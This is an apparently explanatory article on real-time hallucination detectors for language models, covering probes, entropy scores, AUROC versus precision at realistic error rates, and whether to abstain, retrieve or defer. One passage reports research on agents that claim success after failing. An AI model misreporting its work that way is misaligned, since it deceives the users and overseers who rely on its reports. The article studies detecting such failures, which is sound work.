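# Acting on real-time error flags in language models: when to abstain, retrieve or defer

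## What is a real-time error flag, and what can a system do with one?

A real-time error flag is a signal, given while a language model is still producing text, that part of the text is probably wrong. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluently whether or not the content is true, and researchers call the false or unfounded parts hallucinations. A detector, an extra component usually much smaller than the model, scores the text for how likely it is to be wrong. When the score is high enough, the system around the model can decline to answer, look for evidence, or hand the case to a person.

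Researchers usually summarize a detector's quality with the AUROC, which measures how well its scores rank wrong items above correct ones. But users see the wrong answers that the detector missed and the refusals where the model would have been right. How many of each they see depends on choices that the AUROC does not reflect.

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for the history of an appeal. The 500-word answer has the correct parties, statute and outcome, but one sentence gives the date of the ruling as March 2004 instead of late 2006.

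### From tokens to a flag

A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin describe the process in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

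Each of these numbers is the probability that a token comes next, not the probability that the sentence is true. After "The court ruled in March" the loop has to produce another token, and a year fits. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked an open model for a date, in day-month form and only if it knew the answer. Its three attempts, 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, were all wrong.

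The detector runs alongside this loop. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to each token) and gives every token a score between 0 and 1. Suppose that in the lawyer's answer "March" scores 0.35, "20" scores 0.10 and "04" scores 0.82. The system needs one score for the whole date, and Obeso and colleagues use the highest, because often only one or two tokens are wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the final "02". Averaging would give the lawyer's date a score of 0.42, hiding the high score for "04".

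A threshold then turns the score into a decision. The system flags the date if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) apply the threshold to each token separately and join neighbouring tokens above it into one flagged span. A score of 0.82 need not mean an 82% chance of error, since the flag depends only on whether the score is above the threshold.

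### Counting hits and false alarms

Take 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a detector with a fixed threshold:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Four shares describe this table, and each has its own denominator.

- The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong before anyone uses a flag: 20 of 100, or 20%.
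- Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags: 14 of 20, or 70%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct answers that the detector flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong: 14 of 22, or 64%.

Here 36% of the flags are false (8 of 22), even though the FPR is 10%, because the FPR is the share of correct answers that are flagged. The share of flags that are false would be higher if wrong answers were rarer.

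Recall and FPR together make up the operating point, which changes with the threshold. The pair in the table is close to what Obeso and colleagues report for their best probes on long text, but their items are entities, such as names, dates and citations, rather than whole answers. If the lawyer's answer contains forty entities and only the year is false, the error rate is 1 in 40 when counting entities and 1 in 1 when counting answers.

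If the system withholds all 22 flagged answers, its coverage, the share of questions it answers, drops to 78%, and its refusal rate is 22%. Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is 6 of 78, or about 7.7%. Joint risk, the share of all questions that the system answers incorrectly, is 6 of 100. Without the detector, both risks were 20%. Eight of the withheld answers were correct.

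AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The table gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the wrong answer scores higher in 1,440 of them, counting ties as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against FPR as the threshold varies. Because the area averages over the whole curve, detectors with equal areas can perform differently at the threshold a system uses. Obeso and colleagues tested two uncertainty scores on the same long answers from Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. Both had an AUROC of 0.71, but at an FPR of 10% one caught 30% of the invented entities and the other caught 39%.

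### What counts as an error

Many detectors measure uncertainty rather than error itself. They measure how thinly the model spreads its probability over possible continuations, or how much its answers differ when the system asks the same question several times. Uncertainty and error often go together. For example, asking three times for the day-month date above would have revealed that something was wrong.

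A model can be right even when its token probabilities are low, because several correct wordings may be competing for probability. For example, "late in 2006", "in November 2006" and "two years later" could all be true. A model can also be confidently wrong, with nearly all the probability on a false answer.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied confident errors on questions that a model could otherwise answer. They took trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, changed the surrounding prompt (in one version, a child wants help with a school project), and collected the answers that became wrong. They then set the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the threshold, and many correct answers were below it. The models were fairly small, and the range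 covers only this kind of error, so it doesn't estimate the rate for errors in general. The results still show that even a well-chosen certainty threshold will miss some errors.

*HACK* (2025) sorts errors by how certain the model is and by whether it has the knowledge to answer correctly. The lawyer's false year could be any of several types. If it was a guess, a second attempt might produce 2007 and reveal the guess. If the model learned 2004 from a mistaken page in its training data, every attempt may repeat it. *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores stretches of text for uncertainty, documents that uncertainty scores based on consistency between samples miss such errors, because the scores are lowest when the model makes the same false claim every time.

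Whether a statement is wrong also depends on what it is checked against. If the lawyer asked the chatbot to answer from memory, the date is wrong if it does not match the facts. If the lawyer uploaded the judgment and asked for a summary, a statement can also be wrong because the document does not support it. Researchers call the first kind of mistake a factuality error and the second a faithfulness error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates a faithfulness error with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it.

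That summary fails by both standards, but the two do not always agree. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines both. Under faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if any claim in it lacks support in the reference text. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and untrue. A true detail that is missing from the reference is therefore an error only under faithfulness. If the model summarises the uploaded judgment and correctly adds that a higher court later refused to hear the case, a faithfulness detector should flag the addition and a factuality detector should not.

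Faithfulness is often the right target for summaries, as Valjakka and colleagues accept. Problems arise when a developer builds or tests a detector for faithfulness and users expect it to check factual correctness, or the reverse. In Valjakka and colleagues' sample of 900 answers labelled by people for factual correctness, automatic labelling methods that looked for support in a short reference answer erred mostly by marking correct answers as wrong. Obeso and colleagues' probes target errors about the world, and their training does not explicitly cover contradictions of a supplied document.

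### When the detector runs

A detector can run on the question alone, on the text so far, or on the finished answer. With only the question, it can at most predict that the model tends to get questions of this kind wrong. That may be enough to start a search early or refer the lawyer elsewhere, but it cannot identify the year as the error.

A probe scores "04" as soon as the model produces it, in the same pass through the network and with almost no extra computation, so the system can stop generating there. If the chatbot displays text as it is generated, the system must either hold back a few tokens before showing them or visibly retract text the lawyer has already read.

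Checking after the text is complete allows the most thorough work, including searches for every claim, but takes the longest. Obeso and colleagues point out that a single sentence can split into tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and further calls to a model. A detector that scores individual tokens can also run on completed text, as the one that Min and colleagues built does.

*DRIFT* (2026) reports a test on exam questions that require several steps of reasoning. The detector's AUROC was 4.9 points lower when it read only the first 5% of the answer's tokens than when it read all of them, which is a modest loss for an early warning. A single wrong year in the fifth paragraph is harder to catch early, because the opening may give no hint of it.

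### What the system can do

The bluntest response to a flag is abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as refusing to answer a query, and recognises partial forms that mix an answer with a refusal. For the lawyer, the system could drop the whole answer, or leave out the year and admit that it cannot confirm it. If the flag is right, the lawyer avoids a false date, though a full refusal also discards nearly 500 good words. A false flag deprives the lawyer of a correct answer for no benefit. Obeso and colleagues tried a strict rule on short factual questions. As soon as any token scored above the threshold, the system stopped and replied that it did not know. Reducing errors meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical. The same rule would be harsher on long answers, since one false alarm among dozens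 of names and dates would make the system withhold the whole text.

Triggered retrieval keeps the answer and checks the doubtful part. The system searches for the date of the ruling and rewrites the sentence with what it finds. If the flag is correct, this adds a delay and the price of the search, but the lawyer may get the true date, which abstention cannot supply. If the flag is false, the delay and expense bring no benefit, and there is some risk that poor evidence will replace a correct date with a false one. Checking by search also makes mistakes. To label their training data, Obeso and colleagues used a strong model with web search, which they tested on Wikipedia passages where they had planted errors. It found 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

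A system that defers passes the case to a person or a stronger model. A colleague who knows the court's records can settle the date reliably, but the lawyer has to wait, and the colleague spends time on the check even if the flag was wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and the cases in which they report success after failing. When the detector flagged 10% of all runs, it caught 72% of these false successes, but half of the flags were false alarms, so half of a reviewer's checks would have been wasted. The paper therefore treats the detector as a triage signal, not as a monitor that could act alone.

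The system can also show the full answer and mark the doubtful part. A warning takes the operator little effort because it leaves the checking to the reader. A correct warning helps if the lawyer then looks up the date, while a false one wastes the lawyer's time on a lookup or makes the lawyer distrust a sound statement.

Experiments give little reason to rely on readers to use error flags well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the words the model had given low probability raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0% but did not improve accuracy. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested similar highlights on about 400 people. On questions from a law school admission test, only a fixed reminder to verify the advice made people significantly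 better at telling when to follow it, and according to the paper, such reminders may lose their effect as users get used to them. The highlights in both experiments came from token probabilities, so a detector trained on actual errors might do better.

People disagree about what a confidence mark means. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. In their experiment with 5,151 people, marks for confidence and sources had small effects on how people judged a chatbot, and the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. They also cite earlier work in which highlights made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones.

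*SpanUQ* warns that readers may assume that any text without a highlight has been checked. If the detector misses the false date "2004" and highlights a correct date two paragraphs later, the lawyer may look up the correct date and copy the false one into a brief.

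## Where do the flags come from, and how accurate are they?

Whether the lawyer's false "2004" gets a flag depends first on what the detector measures. It can use the probabilities the model already computes, the disagreement between several answers to the same question, the model's activations, or a comparison of the finished text with a document. The slowest of these methods can take about a hundred times as long as the fastest and is often no more accurate.

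### Token probability and entropy

The simplest score is the probability that the model gave to the token it chose. Obeso and colleagues use it in the form of perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by that probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_i = \exp(-\log p(t_i)) = \frac{1}{p(t_i)}$$

A token with probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with probability 0.05 has a perplexity of 20. Entropy takes in the whole distribution, summing over every token *v* that the model could have produced:

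$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Suppose that after "March 20" the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "04", 0.3 to "06" and 0.2 to "05". The entropy is 1.03, using natural logarithms. If the model instead assigns 0.98 to "04" and 0.01 to each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.11. The detector is then unlikely to flag the year, even though the year is still wrong.

Both scores come from the same pass that produces the token, so they add almost no delay. In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), scoring 100 answers by perplexity took 4.5 seconds with a 3-billion-parameter model. But developers can't compute either score if their interface to the model returns only text.

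### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures uncertainty over meanings rather than wordings, so it stays low when a model's possible answers differ only in how they phrase the same fact.

In Obeso and colleagues' version, the system first samples ten answers to the same question. A second language model then looks at each pair and judges whether the first answer implies the second and the second implies the first. Answers that pass in both directions go into the same group, and each group counts as one meaning. The probability of a meaning *c* is the share of the ten answers in its group, and the score is the entropy over the groups:

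$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

If five answers mean 2004, three mean 2006 and two mean 2005, the score is again 1.03. The score ranges from zero, when all ten answers mean the same year even if they word it differently, to 2.30, when each means a different year.

A long answer needs more work, because what the model should say at a given point depends on the preceding text as well as the question. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each entity and let the model continue it ten times. For the lawyer's answer, which has forty entities, this produces 400 short continuations. The second model then makes up to two judgements for each of the 45 possible pairs of continuations, or up to 90 per entity.

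Li and colleagues found that semantic entropy took 444 seconds per 100 short answers, even with five samples instead of ten. Most of that time went into generating the samples. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether the samples contradict the original answer, and lexical similarity, which only compares their words, took nearly as long. However, a developer can run all three methods using only the model's text output.

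### Probes on activations

A probe avoids the sampling. While the model processes a token, each layer of the network holds a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 1.5 gives 0.82, the score of "04" in the lawyer's answer. Computing the score takes almost no time. One of the probes that Li and colleagues timed took 4.8 seconds per 100 answers. The main effort is obtaining the labelled examples from which the probe learns its weights.

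Developers can choose where the probe reads. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes reading before the answer begins from reading after the model has processed it. Obeso and colleagues read every token, at a layer about 95% of the way through the network. Judging each token is harder than judging a whole answer, and *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes score correspondingly lower at it. AUROCs for whole answers are therefore not directly comparable with those for tokens or entities.

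Of these detectors, only a probe can score an answer before the model generates its first token. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested this on seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC before the first token was 0.63, which is better than chance but weak. Once an answer existed, plain token probability did better than the best probe reading on all five models with 410 million parameters or more. On Qwen2.5-7B, token probability had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the probe. These figures come from the paper's results table, and its abstract gives somewhat larger gaps. The probes had only 500 questions to learn from, which may partly explain their weak results.

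Roy and colleagues also tried to use the probe to correct errors. They shifted each model's activations along the direction the probe associated with errors, at six strengths. No wrong answer became correct in any of the seven models. A more elaborate intervention might work, but for now a system that acts on a flag has to get the right answer from somewhere else.

### Classifiers that read the text

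If the lawyer has uploaded the judgment, a separate model can check the answer against it. Such a classifier has learned to estimate whether one text implies another. With *D* for the document and *R* for the response, the score is

$$1 - P(\text{entailment} \mid D, R)$$

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses this formula as a baseline, with the whole document and the whole answer as input. An overall judgement might not reflect a single false detail, such as one wrong year among thirty-nine correct entities, so the paper's own method breaks the material into smaller pieces and checks those.

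Smaller pieces require more comparisons. Checking twenty claims against ten passages takes 200. Each comparison is fast, though. Li and colleagues timed a classifier of this type at about 51 milliseconds to compare the sentences of an answer with five other texts. The delay comes mainly from waiting for the model to finish writing a claim, since the classifier can't check it before then.

Other classifiers work without a document. Min and colleagues trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to read a mathematical solution and score each token. To get training labels, they had four other models mark the errors, and gave more weight to the models that agreed best with a stronger reference. On wrong solutions from a standard set of 500 problems, the smallest detector reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model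 about fifty times its size.

The small detector did worse on correct solutions, where it wrongly flagged about 5% of the tokens, compared with about 0.2% for QwQ-32B. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, its rate of false flags rose to nearly 11%. It found more errors partly because it flagged more tokens overall.

### The main experiment on long answers

Obeso and colleagues ran the fullest test of flags on long text. They started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, including requests for biographies, scientific citations and the background of landmark court cases. Several open models answered the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, using web search, then picked out the names, dates, places, quantities and citations in each answer and labelled each item "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information".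 They trained the probes to treat the last two labels as hallucinated.

Labelling one answer took about 45 seconds and cost about 70 cents. At that price, the roughly 22,000 long answers in the training set come to about 15,000 dollars.

These labels cover whole entities, so training can penalize the probe for giving a low score to a token that isn't wrong. Suppose "March 2004" is labeled "hallucinated" and the probe gives its three tokens, "March", "20" and "04", scores of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.82. The usual training penalty for a token with that label is −log *p*, where *p* is the score, so the penalties are 1.05, 2.30 and 0.20. The largest penalty falls on "20", so training would push the probe to flag a token that the correct year, 2006, also contains.

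The solution is a loss that looks at the highest score in each entity. The false date then costs only 0.20, because one of its tokens already scores high. If the date had been correct, the same scores would cost −log(1 − 0.82), or 1.71, so the probe has to keep every token in a correct entity low. The full loss mixes both kinds of penalty:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

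BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the penalty just described, *y* is the label (1 for hallucinated, 0 otherwise), and *i* and *s* index tokens and entities, respectively. The weight *w* is 10 for tokens inside a labelled entity and 1 elsewhere. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns first from every token and later mainly from the most informative one.

Obeso and colleagues trained two probes. The linear probe leaves the language model unchanged. The LoRA probe also trains low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model's layers, which make errors easier to read from the activations. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by recall at a 10% FPR.

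| Score | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.64 / 0.24 | 0.81 / 0.50 | 0.78 / 0.43 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.65 / 0.24 | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.69 / 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.60 / 0.26 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.40 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.69 |
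| LoRA probe | 0.90 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.65 |

On long answers, the probes detect hallucinations much better than the uncertainty scores do. At the same false alarm rate, the LoRA probe catches 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact, while the uncertainty scores catch between 30% and 39%. The probes also do better on the medical questions, which were not in their training data. But even the best probe misses more than a quarter of the hallucinated entities.

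On MATH the LoRA probe has the higher AUROC, yet at a 10% FPR the linear probe catches more of the wrong solutions.

Errors in short answers are easier for every method to detect, and the case for probes is weaker there. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 on TriviaQA and the linear probe 0.92, which fits what Roy and colleagues found. The test set also inflates every detector's score. Obeso and colleagues asked each trivia question five times and kept only those the model got right every time or wrong every time. Users also ask questions that the model gets right only some of the time, and errors on those are probably harder to detect.

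A probe trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 of AUROC when tested on short ones. A probe trained on short answers lost about 0.10 when tested on long ones, so developers still need to label long text rather than train only on trivia. Asking the model is not enough either. When Obeso and colleagues asked models whether a given sentence in their own output contained a hallucination, the replies had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones.

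A probe attached to one model can also score text that another model wrote, typically with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of what it reaches on its own model's text. Probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to judge. These results suggest a way to monitor a closed model by running its text through an open model with a probe, though Obeso and colleagues tested only open models, and running the second model takes extra compute.

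The LoRA probe's adapters also change the model that writes the answers, a drawback the table does not show. With the default training settings, a judge model preferred the adapted Llama-3.1-8B to the original in only 34% of comparisons on general prompts. When Obeso and colleagues added a training penalty for shifting the model's predictions, that figure rose to 53% and the AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. A developer who wants a LoRA probe therefore has little reason to omit the penalty.

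### How good are the labels?

Every figure in the table measures agreement with Claude's labels, so it matters how often those labels are wrong. The best evidence comes from a test by Obeso and colleagues, in which a language model rephrased Wikipedia passages as chat answers and planted 904 errors, such as altered dates and misattributed quotes. The labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It missed 175 errors, none of which it had picked out for checking.

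The false marks are more troubling than the misses. If 200 of 1,000 entities were wrong, then at these rates 161 wrong entities and 126 correct ones would be labeled "hallucinated", so 44% of those labels would be mistaken. Obeso and colleagues expect facts from Wikipedia to be easier to verify than what models write on their own, so the labels in the main experiment could be less accurate. A human annotator who checked 50 entities agreed with the labels on 84% of them, but with so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

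This noise could raise or lower the AUROC. If a correct but obscure date is labelled "insufficient information", a probe that correctly doesn't flag it loses credit. But the probe was trained on labels from the same labeller, so it can also gain credit by reproducing the labeller's tendency to flag obscure details. On 224 answers, using labels from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, raised the Llama-3.3-70B probe's AUROC slightly, from 0.933 to 0.941. That is mildly reassuring, although two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

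Bad labels can also make a working detector look useless. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two small models and found AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.89 on trivia questions. On a second set of questions, all four scored between 0.46 and 0.59. The cause was the automatic labeller, which compared the words of each answer with a list of options. It marked about 60% of the answers correct, although models of this size usually get fewer than 30% of those questions right.

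### From token scores to one score for the answer

A system that has to decide about a whole answer needs to combine the token scores. It can add them up, average them, take the most extreme one, or take a quantile, which is the value at a chosen position once the scores are in order. Consider three answers with these token probabilities:

| Answer | Sum of log probabilities | Mean | Lowest token probability |
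|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens, each 0.80 | −0.67 | −0.22 | 0.80 |
| 100 tokens, each 0.99 | −1.01 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 tokens, 99 at 0.99 and one at 0.05 | −3.99 | −0.04 | 0.05 |

The sum makes the second answer look less certain than the first, even though the model gave every token in it a higher probability, because the sum grows with length. The mean removes that effect but makes the third answer look more certain than the first, because 99 easy tokens outweigh one very doubtful one. Using the lowest token probability, which is equivalent to using the maximum uncertainty, makes the third answer look the most doubtful without penalizing the second for its length.

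Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, documented this length bias when a small model answers first and hands doubtful cases to a larger one. On French-to-English translation, using the sum sent too many long outputs to the larger model, while using the mean sent too many short ones. Some preference for handing over long outputs was justified, because the longest ones often degenerated into repetition.

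No single quantile worked on every task. On trivia questions, choosing which cases to hand over by their lowest token probability gave results 13% worse than choosing at random, measured by the area under the curve of quality against the share of cases handed over. The 0.4 quantile was 5% better than random. On questions in Swahili, the lowest probability was 7% better than random and the 0.4 quantile was 9% worse. A small network that learned to combine many quantiles was the most consistent, with a gain of 15% on trivia. The models, from Google's FLAN-T5 family, are small and old, so these percentages are out of date, but the arithmetic in the table applies to any model.

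Obeso and colleagues use the maximum throughout, which is compatible with the failure of the extreme value on trivia. They mostly take the maximum within a single entity, typically about five tokens long, and they trained the probe to make its maximum informative. Over a whole answer, the maximum has its own length bias, because each additional token is another chance of a high score.

### Cheap scores against costly ones

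The 2026 benchmarks give little evidence that detectors requiring more compute are better. Li and colleagues compared detectors on 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, code and tool use. On all seven datasets they ran on Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, which uses more compute. The scores were 0.79 and 0.70 on trivia, and 0.81 and 0.57 on multiple-choice science questions.

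Part of that gap may come from the set-up, since Li and colleagues drew five samples and used a fairly small model to compare meanings. Obeso and colleagues drew ten and used GPT-4.1, and the two scores tied at 0.81 on the same trivia dataset. On this evidence, semantic entropy isn't worth the extra sampling for short answers when token probabilities are available. On long answers, however, it caught more of the hallucinated entities than perplexity did at the same false positive rate.

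Probes took most of the top places on the 70B model. On reading comprehension, the best probe scored 0.86, compared with 0.68 for perplexity. But the lead shrank to less than 0.01 on the science questions, and two of the methods that use activations scored below 0.57 on trivia. The better probes also had the advantage of training on examples from each dataset before being tested on it, while perplexity needs no training. No detector of any type reached 0.70 on summaries from the four smaller models in the benchmark.

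Two features of the benchmark call for some caution. GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, assigned the labels. Li and colleagues also used the test data to decide whether a high or a low score should count as a warning, so no detector could fall below 0.5. This makes the weakest detectors look better than they are.

Mittal and Mittal tested detectors on models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. On trivia questions, word overlap between sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.84 with one model, compared with 0.69 for semantic entropy. With the other model, semantic entropy scored 0.89 and word overlap 0.87. They conclude that rankings of detectors reverse from model to model, but the data are too limited to support this. The two models answered only 12 and 5 of their 200 questions correctly, so the margins of error are wide, and two random orderings of four detectors would disagree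 this strongly about one time in six. It is safer to conclude that the methods that need more computation showed no clear advantage over word overlap. Word overlap needs the same sampled answers, so it saves only the computation used to compare their meanings.

A higher AUROC may also bring little benefit at the threshold a system uses. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and trained it on the labels Obeso and colleagues released. On long answers from Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% FPR rose only from 0.69 to 0.70. The paper reports identical four-digit figures for AUROC and accuracy, which suggests a reporting error, so the recall figures are safer to use.

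All of these tests used open models that are well behind the best systems of late 2026. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to detect, since probes were less accurate on text from larger models.

### Errors that escape

Many false statements contain no false entity. An answer might name the right court, parties and date, but say that the court reversed a judgment it had upheld. Obeso and colleagues call such relational errors the core limitation of their approach. Their labelling system sometimes catches them by marking a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy is real but the election may not have happened. But nine out of ten labelled spans have 13 tokens or fewer, so the probes are trained on few examples of this kind of error. The probes' good results on mathematics, where there are no entities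 to label, suggest that they also detect some errors other than false entities.

Scores that measure uncertainty miss confident errors. If all ten samples give 2004, semantic entropy is zero. Probes may do better here, because they are trained to detect errors rather than uncertainty. On the trivia questions that Llama-3.3-70B got either always right or always wrong, the LoRA probe had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for semantic entropy. This is only indirect evidence, since a model can be wrong five times with five different answers, and sampling would detect that. Comparing the answer with a source does not depend on how confident the model is, but it requires a document that gives the date of the ruling.

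## What does a detector's AUROC mean for the errors and refusals users see?

The best probe in the main experiment by Obeso and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers. A developer can't work out from that figure alone how many false statements will reach users or how many correct ones the system will withhold, because both numbers also depend on how common errors are and on the threshold.

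*Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) describes AUROC as recall averaged equally over all false positive rates (FPRs) from 0 to 1. If a system can tolerate an FPR of at most 10%, only the first tenth of that range matters, and it contributes at most 0.10 to the AUROC. Most of a high AUROC therefore comes from thresholds that few operators would choose.

Li and colleagues used AUROC as the primary measure for their 16 detectors. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, a 2026 paper on probes for errors in how models call software tools, recommends it for comparing models with different error rates, because a change in the error rate alone doesn't affect it. For the same reason, a developer who wants to know how many errors and refusals users will see also needs to know the error rate.

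### From recall and FPR to precision

Let π be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the FPR. A share π*r* of all items is wrong and flagged, and a share (1 − π)*f* is correct and flagged. The other quantities follow:

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

$$\text{error among unflagged items} = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{1-\text{flag rate}}$$

If the system withholds every flagged item, its refusal rate is the flag rate, its selective risk is the last quantity, and its joint risk is π(1 − *r*).

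Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated entities in long answers at a false positive rate of 10%. The table shows the results this operating point would give for 1,000 items at three base rates.

| Base rate | Wrong and flagged | Correct and flagged | Precision | Wrong and not flagged | Error among unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 144 | 80 | 64% | 56 | 7.2% |
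| 5% | 36 | 95 | 27% | 14 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% | 3 | 0.3% |

As errors become rarer, the number of true flags falls in proportion, but the number of false flags rises slightly because there are more correct items to flag. At a base rate of 1%, there are about 14 false flags for every true one. Most of this detector's flags are right only if the base rate is above *f*/(*r* + *f*), or about 12%.

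At all three base rates, the error rate among unflagged items is about a third of the rate across all items, even though the detector's precision falls as errors become rarer. The system withholds about 0.6 correct items for each error it catches when 20% of items are wrong, and nearly 14 when 1% are.

A detector with a much lower AUROC can still have a larger share of correct flags if the errors it looks for are more common. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained a small network on a 1.7-billion-parameter model's activations to flag tokens that begin a false passage and tokens that continue one. Beginnings made up 2.4% of the tokens in the test text, and continuations made up 27%. The network's AUROC was 0.90 for beginnings and 0.72 for continuations. Yet 49% of its continuation flags were correct, at a recall of 49%, compared with 32% of its beginning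 flags, at a recall of 39%.

Screening for rare diseases has the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that even a low false-positive rate can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms when the disease is as rare as it is in practice.

### Which base rates are realistic?

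The best public error rates for a chatbot in use come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart released with GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of responses with at least one major error ranged from 4.8% for GPT-5's thinking version to 22.0% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. Wrong claims made up 4.5% of all claims for GPT-5 thinking and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. At those rates, if a detector had a recall of 72% and an FPR of 10%, about three in four of its flags on GPT-5 thinking's claims would be false, and about half of those on GPT-4o's.

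Later figures are lower, but hard to compare. According to the website AIgazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reports errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of responses. The same comparison lists GPT-5's thinking version at 1.1% and 7.3%. GPT-5's claim error rate is a quarter of that in the earlier chart, but its response error rate is higher, so the two tests probably used different prompts or counted errors differently. A developer therefore needs a base rate from the system's own traffic, using the definition of error that its users care about.

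More recent documents don't always report the rate at which a model errs in ordinary use. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested factual accuracy on conversations that users had reported as containing errors. It chose these because they were especially prone to hallucination, so the results don't measure that rate.

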